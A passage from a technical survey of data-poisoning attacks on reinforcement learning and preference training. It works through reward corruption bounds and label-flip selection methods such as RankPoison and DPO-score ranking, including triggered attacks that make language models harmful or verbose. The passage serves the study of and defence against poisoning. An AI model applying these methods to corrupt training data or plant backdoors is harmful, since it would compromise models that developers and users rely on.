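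The simplest attack under this assumption reverses the sign of every reward. A policy that used to earn 10 now appears to earn −10, so the policy that looks best is the worst one the data support, and the learner ends up within δ of it. This guarantee holds for any algorithm that satisfies the assumption. The attack requires a large total change because it alters the reward r in every record by 2|r|. For the 400 vehicle rewards, the total would be about 4,177, compared with 5.44 for the attack that Ma and colleagues calculated, although the two attacks have different goals.

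A version of the attack that changes fewer rewards reverses a random share of them. Researchers often use it to test learners designed to be robust, but it lacks the same guarantee. Suppose the data contain many records for each state-action pair and an attacker reverses the rewards in 30% of them at random. Every pair's average reward shrinks by the same factor, to about 40% of its original value, so the best policy stays the same. A learner that passes this test may still fail against an attacker who chooses the records carefully.

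Xu and colleagues choose which rewards to change by comparing policies. They prove that an attack keeps the learner's true performance below a chosen level if some policy below that level appears better, by more than δ, than every supported policy at or above it. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards it collects, so changing the reward for a state-action pair alters the ranking most when good policies visit that pair often and bad ones rarely do, or the reverse. The researchers' "policy contrast attack" makes bad policies look better than good ones. In experiments on D4RL, a collection of standard datasets for offline learning, it did more damage than random reversal in various settings. They do not prove that the attack makes the smallest possible change, and they note that such an attack would be hard to find when the algorithm is unknown.

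### Dividing a fixed budget among records

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose which records to corrupt by a different measure of influence, the temporal-difference (TD) error. The TD error is the gap between the value the learner currently predicts for an action and the value implied by the recorded reward and next state. Records with larger TD errors change the learner's parameters more during training.

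Their attacker has a fixed total budget C and chooses a change of size e_i for each record, so as to

maximise Σ |TD_i| · e_i subject to Σ e_i² ≤ C.

The solution makes each change proportional to the record's TD error. This follows the same ℓ2 pattern as before, with the TD error measuring the record's effect.

Suppose one record has a TD error of 10, nine others have errors of 1, and the budget C is 1. Changes proportional to the errors give a total of 10.44. Equal changes give only 6.01, while using the whole budget on the first record gives 10. Nearly all the gain over equal changes therefore comes from finding the one influential record. If all ten errors were the same, proportional and equal changes would give the same total.

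The proof shows that this is the best way to maximise the weighted sum, but not that it does the most damage to the policy. Qiu and colleagues link the two with an approximation, using the TD error in place of a record's full effect on the trained network. Their method can also alter the recorded states, so its budget isn't comparable with the reward changes in Ma and colleagues' work.

The paper's main experiment uses Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, with four offline learning algorithms and seven budget settings. The score is the total reward the trained robot earns in the unaltered environment, averaged over five runs. The strongest rival method, local greedy, also picks records with large TD errors but gives each the same limit. These are the scores at the setting where the proportional attack did the most damage:

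| Learner | No attack | Random noise | Local greedy | Proportional to TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3718 | 3152 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2984 | 2751 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2763 | 2526 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1779 | 1746 | 1291 | 1197 |

At its least damaging setting, the proportional attack lowered CQL's score by 27.6%, to 2693, and IQL's by 14.2%, to 1527.

The paper claims that its proportional attack beats local greedy in every configuration, but its results show this in only 27 of 28. In the exception, CQL scored 924 under the proportional attack and 859 under local greedy. The results for IQL also cast some doubt on the TD error as a guide to influence. In three of the seven settings, changing randomly chosen records did more damage than local greedy, which picks the records with the largest errors. The paper gives averages without their spread, so some of the smaller differences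 could be due to chance. It also doesn't explain how it matched the proportional attack's overall budget to local greedy's limit on each record, so it's hard to tell how much of the extra damage comes from better allocation.

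## Corrupting rewards while the learner is still acting

A learner that acts while it trains keeps producing new records. Even after it adopts the target policy, it occasionally tries other actions in case one is better. If the attacker left the rewards for those trials alone, the learner would eventually learn that the target policy is not the best one. The attacker therefore has to keep corrupting rewards for as long as training lasts, and the key measure is how fast the total corruption grows with the number of steps, T.

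### Paying only when the learner strays

In the earlier two-state example, where actions fail 10% of the time, one attack lowers only the reward for staying, from 1 to −0.11. The attacker changes the reward by 1.11 each time the learner chooses to stay and doesn't change it when the learner chooses to move. The other attack changes the rewards for both actions, so the attacker alters the reward by 0.56 at every step, even when the learner does exactly what the attacker wants.

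If the attacker changes only the reward for staying, the total corruption depends on how often the learner stays. Researchers bound the number of stays using regret, the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what the learner earned. A learner that kept choosing badly at a constant rate would have regret proportional to T. Better algorithms try apparently inferior actions less and less often, and the best have regret of order √T.

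Under attack, this guarantee applies to the altered rewards, because the learner never sees the real ones. Each time the learner stays, it loses 0.11 compared with moving. A learner with regret R has therefore stayed R/0.11 = 9R times, and the attacker has changed the rewards by a total of 1.11 × 9R = 10R. If the regret is √T, the total change is 10√T.

Some learners instead pick an action at random on a fixed share of steps. If that share is 10%, half of those random picks are to stay, and the attacker has to keep changing rewards by an average of about 0.056 per step indefinitely.

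| Learner | Rewards changed | Cost after 10,000 steps | Cost after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of √T | Staying only | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Random action on 10% of steps | Staying only | 556 | 55,556 |
| Any | Staying and moving | 5,556 | 555,556 |

Rakhsha and colleagues prove a general version. If the target policy beats every other policy by a margin ε under the altered rewards, the expected number of steps on which the learner departs from it is at most

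(μ/ε) · (expected regret + a constant).

Here μ is the largest share of time that any neighbour of the target policy spends in the state where the two policies differ. Multiplying this number by the largest change to any reward gives a limit on the expected total change to the rewards. In the example, μ/ε is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the constant is zero, so the limit is exact.

A larger margin can reduce the total corruption needed here, which it never does on a stored dataset. Each change to a reward must be bigger, but each departure from the target policy also adds more to the learner's regret, so a learner with the same total regret departs less often. In the example, the total corruption is (1 + 0.9/ε)R for a margin of ε, which is 10R when the margin is 0.1 and 2R when it is 0.9. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because regret tends to rise with the range of the rewards.

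Rakhsha and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack in a simulated environment with four states. The learner used UCRL, an algorithm with a proven limit on its regret, and the attacker knew the environment but not the algorithm. The average change to the rewards per step fell towards zero when the attacker changed only the rewards for non-target actions. But when the attacker used the reward function that requires the least change against an agent that plans once, the total change grew in proportion to time.

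### A limit on each change

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues limit how far the attacker can change any one reward and ask whether the attack can succeed at all. Their learner uses Q-learning, so it keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random. The attacker knows the environment and can see the table.

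Let β be the limit on each change. In the long run, no attack can push an entry in the table up or down by more than β/(1 − γ). Let Δ again be the largest shortfall of the target action in any state, this time without a margin. The attack fails if β is below ½(1 − γ)Δ, because the attacker then can't close this gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a successful attack exists if β is above ½(1 + γ)Δ. The theorems don't cover values of β between these two thresholds. Ma and colleagues found the same factors for stored data.

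If the changes are so small that β is below ½(1 − γ) times the smallest lead the best action has over the second-best in any state, the learner is guaranteed to end up with the policy it would have learned without an attack.

In the original two-state example, where actions never fail, Δ is 1. Attacks are impossible if β is below 0.05 and possible if it is above 0.95. The upper threshold can be well above the β an attacker needs. Here, any β above 0.5 is enough, because the attacker can then, in both states, make the reward for moving higher than the reward for staying.

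Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the number of steps on which the learner's table does not produce the target policy. If the attack's changes to the reward depend only on the current state, action and next state, this number can be exponential in the number of states, because the attacker has to wait for random exploration to bring the learner to the states the attacker cares about.

An adaptive attack uses the table to speed this up. The attacker picks the most distant state where it wants a particular action and sets rewards that lead the learner there. Once the learner prefers the wanted action in that state, the attacker moves on to the next one while preserving what the learner has already learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time in grid-like environments, provided the attacker targets few states and the limit β is large enough never to constrain the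 attack.

The main example is a row of five states with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants a learner at the other end to keep walking into the wall. Attacks are impossible if β is below 0.0069 and possible if it is above 0.132. With β at 0.2 and a non-adaptive attack, the learner did not have the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. With β at 1, the average was 30.4 steps under the adaptive attack and 13 under a version refined by a second reinforcement learner.

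The adaptive attack also had a looser limit, so adaptivity may not explain the whole gap between 9,430 and 30.4. But loosening the limit did little for the best non-adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues found. With β at 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. A faster attack may also make larger changes to rewards, so the total change isn't necessarily smaller.

### When rewards have to stay in a fixed range

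Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that train in T separate episodes of fixed length. They prove that if every reported reward must lie between 0 and 1, there are some target policies that an attacker who changes only rewards cannot make the learner adopt. Their attacker, too, must leave the rewards for target actions unchanged.

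For example, a learner might go through one of two doors in each episode and then collect a reward in the room behind it.

- The left door pays 0.1 and leads to a poor room or a rich room with equal probability.
- The right door pays 0.5 and always leads to the rich room.
- The poor room pays 0.1 and the rich room pays 1.

The attacker wants the learner to go left, which is worth 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.65. Going right is worth 1.5. The attacker can lower the reported reward for the right door only to 0, and going right is then still worth 1 because of the room behind it. The attacker could close the remaining gap of 0.35 by lowering the reward in the rich room, but a learner that goes left reaches that room in half of all episodes, so the attacker would have to alter rewards by 0.35 per episode on average. Raising the reward for the left door or the poor room would require just as much alteration.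 Over 10,000 episodes, the changes would total 3,500.

Without the limits on rewards, the attacker can report −1 for the right door. Going right is then worth 0, and the attacker needs to corrupt a reward only when the learner tries it. Rangi and colleagues show that, when rewards are unbounded, an attacker can force any target policy on any learner with regret of order √T using total corruption of Õ(√T), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment beforehand.

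An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions can succeed with bounded rewards. Whenever the learner chooses the right door, the attacker sends it through the left one and reports a reward of 0. Choosing right then appears to be worth 0.55, less than the 0.65 for choosing left. This attack also requires Õ(√T) corruptions, counting both changed rewards and replaced actions.

Rangi and colleagues argue that no attack can succeed against every such learner if the total corruption, C, grows more slowly than √T. They point to an existing algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is of order √T + C². At that level of corruption, its regret grows more slowly than T, so it can't be following an inferior target policy in a constant share of episodes.

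### Three numbers for deep learners

These results depend on tables or proven regret limits, which learners built on neural networks usually lack. For such learners, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attack by three numbers instead of looking for a minimum:

- V, the expected performance, in the real environment, of the best policy the learner finds under attack;
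- B, the largest change to any single reward;
- C, the expected number of steps on which the attacker changes the reward.

An attack with these values is (V, B, C)-efficient, and the attacker wants all three to be low. The attacker has no target policy and only wants the learner to do badly. One attack is clearly better than another if at least one of its values is lower and none is higher. If it has a lower V but a higher C, the definition doesn't rank the two attacks.

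Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works. The attacker makes up a second reward function and reports rewards from it throughout training, so the learner is in effect training in an ordinary, unchanging environment. The paper also assumes that a competent learner in any such environment will very probably find a nearly optimal policy, and that its actions will on average differ from the best ones by at most a small fraction δ. Under attack, the learner will therefore very probably find a policy that is nearly optimal for the false rewards.

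This assumption replaces the regret limit. Suppose training lasts a million steps, δ is 0.01 and the learner chooses from a short list of actions. If the false rewards differ from the real ones only for actions the attacker wants to discourage, the attacker changes at most about 10,000 rewards. The argument is weaker for a robot whose actions are continuous forces, because the learner's average distance from the desired action can be 1% even if it never takes exactly that action. The attacker therefore needs to tolerate small deviations to keep C low.

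Xu and colleagues tested their two attacks on several widely used deep learning algorithms in standard control tasks. They report that the attacks greatly reduced performance in most tests while changing rewards on a small fraction of steps.

### Which linear environments are open to attack

*When Can You Poison Rewards?*, by Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, gives a test for whether an attacker can force a given target policy cheaply. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, a class that includes environments with too many states for a table. Each episode has H steps. A vector φ(s,a) of d numbers, with length at most 1, describes each state and action. At step h, the reward and the probability of each next state s′ are

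r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ_h and P_h(s′|s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) · P_h,i(s′).

The vector θ_h has length at most √d, and each P_h,i is a fixed probability distribution over next states. Values are then also linear in φ. The tabular setting is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own coordinate.

The paper calls an environment attackable for a target policy π† if, against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, some attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that also grows more slowly than T. To test this, one looks for false reward vectors θ†_h that

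maximise ε

subject to Q†_h(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s,a) + ε for every other action a,

φ(s,π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s,π†(s)) · θ_h,

and ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d,

at every step h and in every state s that the target policy reaches. Q† is the value under the false rewards. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε, written ε*, is above zero. Like the attacks on stored datasets, this is a convex problem.

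The middle equation keeps the true rewards for target actions, so the attacker corrupts nothing while the learner takes those actions. If ε* is positive, then by the regret argument the learner departs from the target policy at most regret/ε* times, and each departure requires a bounded amount of corruption.

The equation also makes some attacks impossible. Suppose each episode has one step and two actions. The target action has features (0.5, 0) and its rival has (1, 0). If θ is (0.6, 0), the target's reward is 0.3 and the rival's is 0.6. Any linear reward function that gives the target 0.3 must give the rival 0.6, so ε* is −0.3. If the rival's features are (0.8, 0.6) instead, its reward is 0.48, and the attacker can reduce it by lowering the second weight. The length limit allows a second weight as low as −1.28, which reduces the rival's reward to −0.29, so ε* is about 0.59.

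### Why a failed test makes attacks expensive

The learner in the proof is LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special protection against poisoning. It fits a linear function to all the data it has seen, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total. If an attack succeeds, the learner takes target actions in nearly every episode, so the number of records it collects about them grows in proportion to T. The total corruption grows more slowly than T, so its average effect on those records approaches zero. The learner therefore learns accurate values for target actions and for any action whose features are a combination of theirs.

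In the example with ε* = −0.3, the learner can infer from the target action alone that the rival earns 0.6. Suppose the attacker reports −1 whenever the learner tries the rival. If we ignore the bonus, the learner has to try the rival more than 15 times for every 100 records of the target before the rival's fitted reward falls below the target's. Because the false reports must outweigh the accumulating records of the target, the number the attacker needs grows in proportion to T.

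The general proof works by contradiction. A learner that keeps choosing the target policy must have estimates under which that policy is at least as good as any alternative. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn those estimates into false reward vectors that satisfy all the conditions with ε at least zero, which is impossible if ε* is negative. The argument for ε* = 0 covers only false rewards of the kind the test searches for. The proof also uses a version of LSVI-UCB that keeps its weights closer to zero than the original does. A negative ε* means that this learner resists attacks that use little corruption, but other learners may not.

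The paper says the proof still works if a limit on each change replaces the limit on the length of θ†. For tables, it derives ε* = 2(β − β₃)/(1 + γ), where β₃ is Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold. In their five-state example, β₃ is 0.132, so the formula gives a negative ε* when β is 0.1, yet their attacks worked at that limit. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the two papers define cost differently and Zhang and colleagues allow changes to target rewards. Still, a negative ε* from this formula shouldn't be read as proof that no attack will work.

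An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack whose total corruption over T episodes is of order T^(3/4), under several further assumptions about the learner and the data. A longer first stage gives better estimates but requires more corruption, and the best length is about √T episodes. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the total corruption is about 31,600 and the first stage lasts 1,000 episodes.

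### Tests on simulated robots

Because realistic control problems are rarely linear, the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make three simulated tasks approximately linear, then applied their test to the result. They obtained each target policy by training on a modified reward. Under the target policies, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, runs backwards, the car in MountainCar climbs the wrong hill, and the learner in Pendulum holds the pendulum out sideways instead of upright.

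Training the network involves chance, so repeated training on the same task produced different features, some with a positive ε* and some without. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions that the test classed as attackable and 100 classed as robust, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's cumulative changes levelled off and whether the learner adopted the target behaviour. The table shows how often each result matched the prediction.

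| Task | Attackable: changes levelled off | Attackable: target adopted | Robust: changes kept growing | Robust: target not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Predictions of success were more reliable than predictions of failure. In 7% to 12% of the versions classed as robust, the learner adopted the target behaviour anyway. Approximation could explain this, because the researchers had to estimate both the features and the quantities in the test. The same task can be classed as robust or not depending on which features the network learns, so a robust result applies only to one learned version of Half-Cheetah. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold in the original, non-linear environment.

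## Choosing which preference labels to flip

A preference label has only two values, so an attacker can choose which labels to flip but not how far to change each one, as they could with rewards. Which labels they choose determines how many they must flip for the attack to succeed.

Flipping labels at random wastes most of the flips. Suppose that on every topic, annotators prefer a polite answer to a rude one in 80% of comparisons. Flipping 5% of all labels at random lowers this share only to 77%, and no random flip rate below 50% would make annotators appear to prefer rude answers. But suppose the attacker wants rude answers on just one topic, which accounts for 5% of the comparisons. The attacker can then flip only the votes for polite answers on that topic, which make up 4% of all labels, and every vote on the topic will favour the rude answer.

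### Why some flips do more than others

For a reward model with fixed features, flipping one preference label changes the slope of the loss by the same amount whatever the model's weights are. Let θ be the weights and v the rejected response's feature vector minus the preferred one's. The comparison adds σ(θ·v)·v to the slope before the flip and −σ(−θ·v)·v after it. Because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the flip changes the slope by exactly −v. Yang and colleagues show that flips also shift the slope by a fixed amount in DPO if the policy is log-linear (a simple kind of policy built on fixed features).

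Training then moves the weights until the slope is zero again. If the attacker wants to raise some quantity g·θ, such as the score of one response, the flip raises it by about

g · H⁻¹v,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A flip therefore has a large influence if the two responses differ greatly in ways that matter to the attacker and few other comparisons involve those differences. If the responses are nearly identical, v is close to zero and the flip does almost nothing. If the result is negative, the flip works against the attacker.

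### Ranking flips by how much they serve the goal

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a language model give longer answers. Providers often charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers cost users more. The attack, called RankPoison, selects labels in three steps:

1. Keep only comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter response.
2. Of these, keep the ones to which a reward model trained on clean data gives the most similar scores, up to 25% of the dataset.
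3. Flip the labels with the largest difference in length.

The second step is a quality filter meant to preserve the model's other behaviour. Flipping a label changes the loss by the gap between the two scores, so flips that pass the filter conflict little with what the model learns about harmlessness from the clean data.

Wang and colleagues ran RLHF on LLaMA-7B, using harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons. They flipped 5% of the labels.

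| Attack | Average answer (tokens) | Longer answer than the clean model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| Random | 73.5 | 57.1% of prompts | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% of prompts | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the filter | 116.1 | 82.4% of prompts | 16.7% |

The random attack also picks only comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter response, so each of its flips favours length. The difference between 57.1% and 73.1% therefore shows the benefit of choosing among flips that all favour length, and fully random flips would probably do worse than the random attack. The filter reduces the effect on length, so the number of flips an attacker needs also depends on whether the model must stay harmless.

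At a flip rate of 1%, neither attack made most answers longer. RankPoison needed at least 3%, and its effect declined above 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the filter, which leaves fewer comparisons with large length differences to choose from. But an attacker who is allowed to flip more labels doesn't have to flip them all, so the decline means RankPoison did not find the best set of flips at the higher rates.

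A triggered version of RankPoison flips only labels for questions containing the word "How". The resulting model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.2% of "How" questions and 54.4% of other prompts, compared with 45.9% and 37.6% when the labels to flip were chosen at random. When the goal was longer answers in general, RankPoison also beat random selection on LLaMA-13B (73.7% to 64.9%) and on a second dataset, hh-rlhf (69.1% to 42.7%). On an older model, OPT-6.7B, it reached only 50.2%, compared with 43.6% for random selection.

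A flip's effect on the reward model only imperfectly predicts its effect on the policy. The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 41.5% of test comparisons, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. This fairly small shift led to answers 36% longer. When Wang and colleagues varied how long they trained the reward model, the version that favoured length most led to the shortest answers after the second stage of RLHF.

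A simpler rule is to select labels by topic alone. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider an attacker who runs the training software a developer uses. The attacker uses a classifier to find comparisons that involve hate speech, then flips the labels on a random share of them. Flipping all of these labels lowered the accuracy of two small reward models, DistilBERT from 65.7% to 59.1% and GPT-2 from 66.7% to 63.4%. However, GPT-2's accuracy was slightly higher after flipping half of them than after flipping a quarter. These are shares of the hate-speech comparisons, not of the whole dataset.

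### Gradients or similarity

Wu and colleagues' *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* compares two ways of promoting or demoting a chosen response. The gradient-based method treats labels as if they could change by small amounts and estimates each label's influence with a version of the formula above. It then averages these estimates over several randomly initialised networks and flips the labels with the largest averages.

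The other method ranks comparisons by how closely one of their responses resembles the target, which is the response to be promoted or demoted. To promote the target, the method flips the labels of comparisons whose rejected response is most similar to it. Each flip raises the score of a similar response, which tends to raise the target's score too. To demote the target, the method flips the labels of comparisons whose preferred response is most similar to it. Similarity can be measured by the original features, by features the reward model has learned, or by the scores a clean reward model gives.

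The researchers chose difficult targets, promoting the response with the lowest score under a clean reward model. As before, success is how often the target scores at least as high as other responses. The tasks included simulated robots (Hopper, Reacher and Walker2D), Atari games and Amazon product reviews.

| Data | Flip rate | Success of the best promotion attack | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
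| Language model safety | 0.3% | 100% | Similarity (gradients not tested) |
| Hopper | 10% | About 90% | Gradients |
| Reacher and Walker2D | 10% | Just over 50% | Gradients |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% | Little difference |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% | Similarity |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% | Gradients, slightly |

Neither method is consistently better. The gradient method should be more accurate, but it runs into the difficulties with neural networks described earlier. On the robot tasks, for example, a version that started from a single pre-trained network had almost no success. Wu and colleagues compare their methods with each other and report no success rates for random flips, so their results don't show how many fewer flips either method needs than random selection.

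The language model result comes from a single run with LLaMA-7B and a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons, so a flip rate of 0.3% means about 90 flipped labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure to the same few prompts and responses appearing in many comparisons, which lets the attacker find many near-copies of the target. They also trained a policy on the poisoned reward model, using a randomly chosen response as the target. The policy gave that response less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time at a flip rate of 1%, and 99% at 5%.

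RankPoison failed with 1% of labels flipped, using the same language model and data from the same collection. But promoting one response is a much narrower goal than lengthening answers to every kind of question, so the two results don't show that selecting labels by similarity is more efficient.

### Influential examples for DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) aim to make models harmful in general, either always or only when the prompt contains a trigger. They first train a policy on clean data with DPO. For each comparison, they then use the reward formula behind DPO to calculate the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus its implied reward for the rejected one. They call this difference the DPO score and flip the labels of the comparisons with the highest scores, which the clean policy fits best.

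RankPoison's filter instead keeps comparisons with small leads, because that attack is meant to leave harmlessness intact. The influence formula suggests why large leads suit an attacker who wants to destroy harmlessness. With fixed features, the lead is −θ·v. If the attacker wants to undo the clean reward, g is −θ, so the lead equals g·v, which is the flip's influence without the correction for other comparisons.

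The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness from Anthropic. In the triggered attack, the attacker both flips the label and adds the trigger to the prompt, so an annotator who can only record preferences couldn't carry it out. The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. The first measure is GPT-4's rating of how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The second uses a clean reward model to compare answers with and without the trigger, and a higher number means a stronger attack.

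| Comparisons poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, DPO score | Reward measure, random | Reward measure, DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, chosen by DPO score, had as much effect on GPT-4's ratings as poisoning 4% at random. When the effect was measured by reward, choosing by DPO score reduced the number of comparisons needed by somewhat less than a factor of eight. At 0.1%, or about 43 comparisons, selection made little difference.

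Without a trigger, the attack consists only of label flips and needs far more of them. On Mistral 7B, flipping 25% of labels, chosen by DPO score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which on average leaves the labels no more informative than coin tosses. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider a flip rate of 25% impractical.

The most influential comparisons also vary from model to model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% by DPO score, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who ranks comparisons using a different model from the one being trained may lose much of the benefit. The training method may matter too. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that in an earlier study of two-stage RLHF by Rando and Tramèr, choosing comparisons with the largest reward gaps didn't make poisoning more efficient. They suspect that training a reward model first makes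 RLHF more robust to this kind of selection.

All these language models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the flip rates may not apply to current systems. However, *PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found that larger models are not always more resistant to poisoned preference data.

### What a ranking leaves out

For a single training step, the attacker's best method can be to rank the labels individually and flip those with the largest effects. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove this for a standard kind of classifier in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. The method works because the learner averages the contributions of all the examples, so the effects of separate flips add up. The proof doesn't extend to a whole training run, because each step changes the model and therefore the effects of later flips.

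Even when the effects of flips add up, an attacker who picks them by rank can waste flips if the goal has more than one part. Suppose the attacker wants answers that are both longer and more exclamatory, and each change needs a total push of at least 4. Ten of the available flips each push length by 3, and another ten each push exclamation by 2. If the attacker ranks flips by size of push, all ten length flips come before the first exclamation flip, so reaching the goal takes 12 flips, when two of each kind would be enough.

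The effect of a flip can also depend on the flips already made. In the earlier example of eight annotators, two of whom prefer y, the first flip raises y's score relative to z's by 0.59, the second by 0.51 and the fifth by 0.85, although the labels are interchangeable. A ranking based on the clean data would give each flip an influence of 0.67.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to avoid redundant flips by grouping the high-scoring comparisons by topic and drawing evenly from each group, but this didn't improve the attack. However, they grouped comparisons by prompt text rather than by feature difference, and flips are redundant when their feature differences are similar.

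These rankings don't prove that a smaller set of flips would fail. When RankPoison fails after flipping 1% of the labels, flipping a different 1% might still succeed. Kusaka and colleagues point out that the studies by Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues are empirical and don't establish the minimum number of flips needed.

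## Reaching the same learned reward with fewer label changes

The attacks described so far flip labels to push the learner towards a goal. Kusaka and colleagues instead start from a finished attack and look for sets of labels with fewer changes that would make the learner learn the same reward function. With fixed features, the labels affect training only through one weighted sum, so many sets of labels lead to the same reward.

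### One sum carries all the information in the labels

Let v_i be the feature difference in comparison i, here always the first response's vector minus the second's, whichever the annotator preferred. Let θ_i be the probability that the label favours the first response. (θ stood for weights earlier, but from here on it stands for labels.) With one annotator, θ_i is 1 or 0. If seven of ten annotators prefer the first response, it is 0.7. If r is the list of learned weights, the first response leads by r·v_i points, and the loss is

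L(r) = −Σ [θ_i log σ(r·v_i) + (1 − θ_i) log σ(−r·v_i)].

Since −log σ(t) equals log(1 + e^t) − t, and −log σ(−t) equals log(1 + e^t), this simplifies to

L(r) = Σ log(1 + e^(r·v_i)) − r · Σ θ_i v_i.

Only the second sum contains the labels. It adds up the feature differences, each weighted by its label. If the feature differences are the columns of a matrix Φ and the labels form a vector θ, this sum is Φθ, which has one entry per feature, however many comparisons there are. Two sets of labels with the same Φθ therefore give the same loss for every r, and so the same optimum.

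Kusaka and colleagues prove the result from the slope of the loss, which is zero when

Φθ = Σ σ(r·v_i) v_i.

The trained model's predicted probabilities must give the same weighted sum as the labels. Because the whole loss function stays the same, the result also holds if the developer adds a penalty on large weights. It also holds if training stops early, provided each step uses the full dataset. The same algebra works for DPO with a log-linear policy.

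The optimum also has to exist and be unique. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the feature difference of any possible pair of responses is a combination of the feature differences in the dataset. Otherwise the data would leave some weights undetermined, and rewards that fit the data equally well could lead to different policies. The assumption normally holds when there are more comparisons than features, and it held for all the language models they used.

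There may still be no finite optimum. If some set of weights agrees with every label, doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that, for normally distributed features and in the limit of large datasets, a finite optimum almost certainly does not exist once the ratio of features to observations passes a threshold. Without a finite optimum, labels with the same Φθ still give the same loss, but the learned weights depend on when training stops.

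### Three flips replaced by one

Suppose a reward model has one feature and trains on five comparisons. The feature differences are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 1, and the clean labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. In a first attempt, an attacker flips the first three labels.

| Comparison | Feature difference | Clean label | Original attack | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
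| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Φθ | | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Learned weight | | 1.21 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The learned weight r solves 4σ(r) + 3σ(3r) = Φθ. On the clean data, Φθ is 6 and r is about 1.21, so the model gives higher scores to responses with more of the feature. The original attack flips three labels, each lowering Φθ by 1. This brings r to about −0.16, so responses with less of the feature now score higher. Flipping only the fourth label also lowers Φθ by 3, so the two attacks produce exactly the same reward, although their labels disagree on four of the five comparisons.

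The fourth flip has the same effect as three others combined because its two responses differ three times as much. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defence for DPO on the same property. With several features, the direction of the difference also matters. A flip that mostly changes the weight on politeness, however large the change, can't replace three that change the weight on length.

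### The attacker's problem without the inner search

Let θ_O be the original labels, θ_A the labels after the original attack, and ζ the changes made by a new attack. Kusaka and colleagues' first theorem turns the attacker's two nested searches into a single problem:

minimise ‖ζ‖

subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1 for every comparison.

The first condition keeps the learned reward the same as under the original attack, and the second keeps every label probability between 0 and 1. Both are linear, so this is again a convex problem, and solving it doesn't require training a model. The original attack satisfies both conditions, so the solution can't change the labels more than that attack does.

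If the attacker measures cost by ℓ1, the total change in probability, the problem becomes a linear program. Each change is split into an increase ζ⁺ and a decrease ζ⁻:

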